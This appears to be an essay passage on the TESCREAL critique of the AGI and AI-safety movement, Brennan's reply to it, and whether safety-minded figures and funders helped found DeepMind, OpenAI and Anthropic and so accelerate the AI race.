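Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials. These are transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to radically enhance themselves), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

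They trace the values behind this project to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and of "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to work instead on well-defined tasks, for which people can write safety protocols.

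The personal connections are real. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg had all belonged to the Extropians. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the argument, lists Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz among the movement's billionaire funders, and all four also paid for AI safety research. In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list. Torres, who found the email, treats it as evidence of a hateful form of eugenics. Bostrom has repudiated it.

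Silva connects this history to the safety rules that AI companies write for themselves, which focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva objects that companies write these rules without democratic deliberation, and that racial harm plays no part in determining when a company must act.

Brennan replies that shared assumptions don't amount to one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Both expect the future to become very strange very soon, but Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats, who belong to different parties even though they both believe in elections. Someone can also worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is mostly factual, about whether AI could cause human extinction within a few decades.

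Both sides have a stake. Torres spent ten years in the movement, partly working on AI safety, before turning against it. Asterisk, which published Brennan's reply, receives money from Open Philanthropy.

The shared history helps explain where the field found its first recruits and why questions about superintelligence seemed natural to them. It is much weaker evidence about the beliefs of researchers who joined after 2022. It also cannot show whether a machine with a badly specified goal would be dangerous, because an argument can be sound even if the people who first made it held repugnant views.

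### Did the field help start the race?

One charge is that people who feared advanced AI helped bring it about. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement, as did AI safety itself. In Torres's view, the hope of profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions, but not why the founders set out to build AGI. Torres thinks that without the TESCREAL ideologies almost nobody would be talking about AGI today.

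There are links to all three companies.

DeepMind's Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. By the usual account, he and his co-founder Shane Legg had met Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of their first large investors. If so, the Summit helped raise money for a leading AI company as well as for the institute.

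Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, eleven months after Musk's gift to FLI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes Altman's decision to co-found OpenAI to writings about AI doom that also inspire the industry's opponents. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board.

Anthropic's co-founder Amodei had advised GiveWell and reviewed proposals for FLI. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021.

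Safety research may also have contributed to the growth. Leike and Christiano helped develop a training method that makes language models follow instructions, which is much of what makes them worth paying for.

Many of these people would reply that they were trying to make an unavoidable technology safer. A donor who expected someone to build AGI could reasonably prefer the builder to be a company that worried about the risks, and a seat on its board might offer some influence. This explains their motives, but the results could still have been bad.

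The race might also have started without the movement. Universities developed the foundations of modern AI, and Transformer points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model needed only a handful of graphics processors. In theory, a university laboratory could have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. Once somebody had shown that such models were useful, large companies would have had an obvious commercial reason to compete. On this view, the movement may have brought the race forward by an unknown number of years.

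Ough is more cautious than Torres. He thinks Altman and others might have been less aware of AGI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. He also thinks the world would still have invented AI governance without FHI, but later and with less talent. These are one journalist's judgements and would be hard to test. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI's influence had been good or bad.

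Much the same evidence is used to credit the early institutes with creating AI safety research and to blame them for helping create AI companies. Their supporters cite Altman's praise for *Superintelligence* and the FHI researchers who went on to AI companies as signs of success. If those links are strong enough to show that the institutes helped create the field, they are also some evidence that the institutes helped create the companies. Doubts about whether a book could lead to the founding of OpenAI apply equally to the claim that it started a research field.

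FHI saw the danger of a race early. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI projects mathematically and showed that a winner-takes-all contest might push developers to favour speed over caution. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly saw themselves in a race they couldn't safely slow on their own, and were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd" to anyone who had grasped the stakes.
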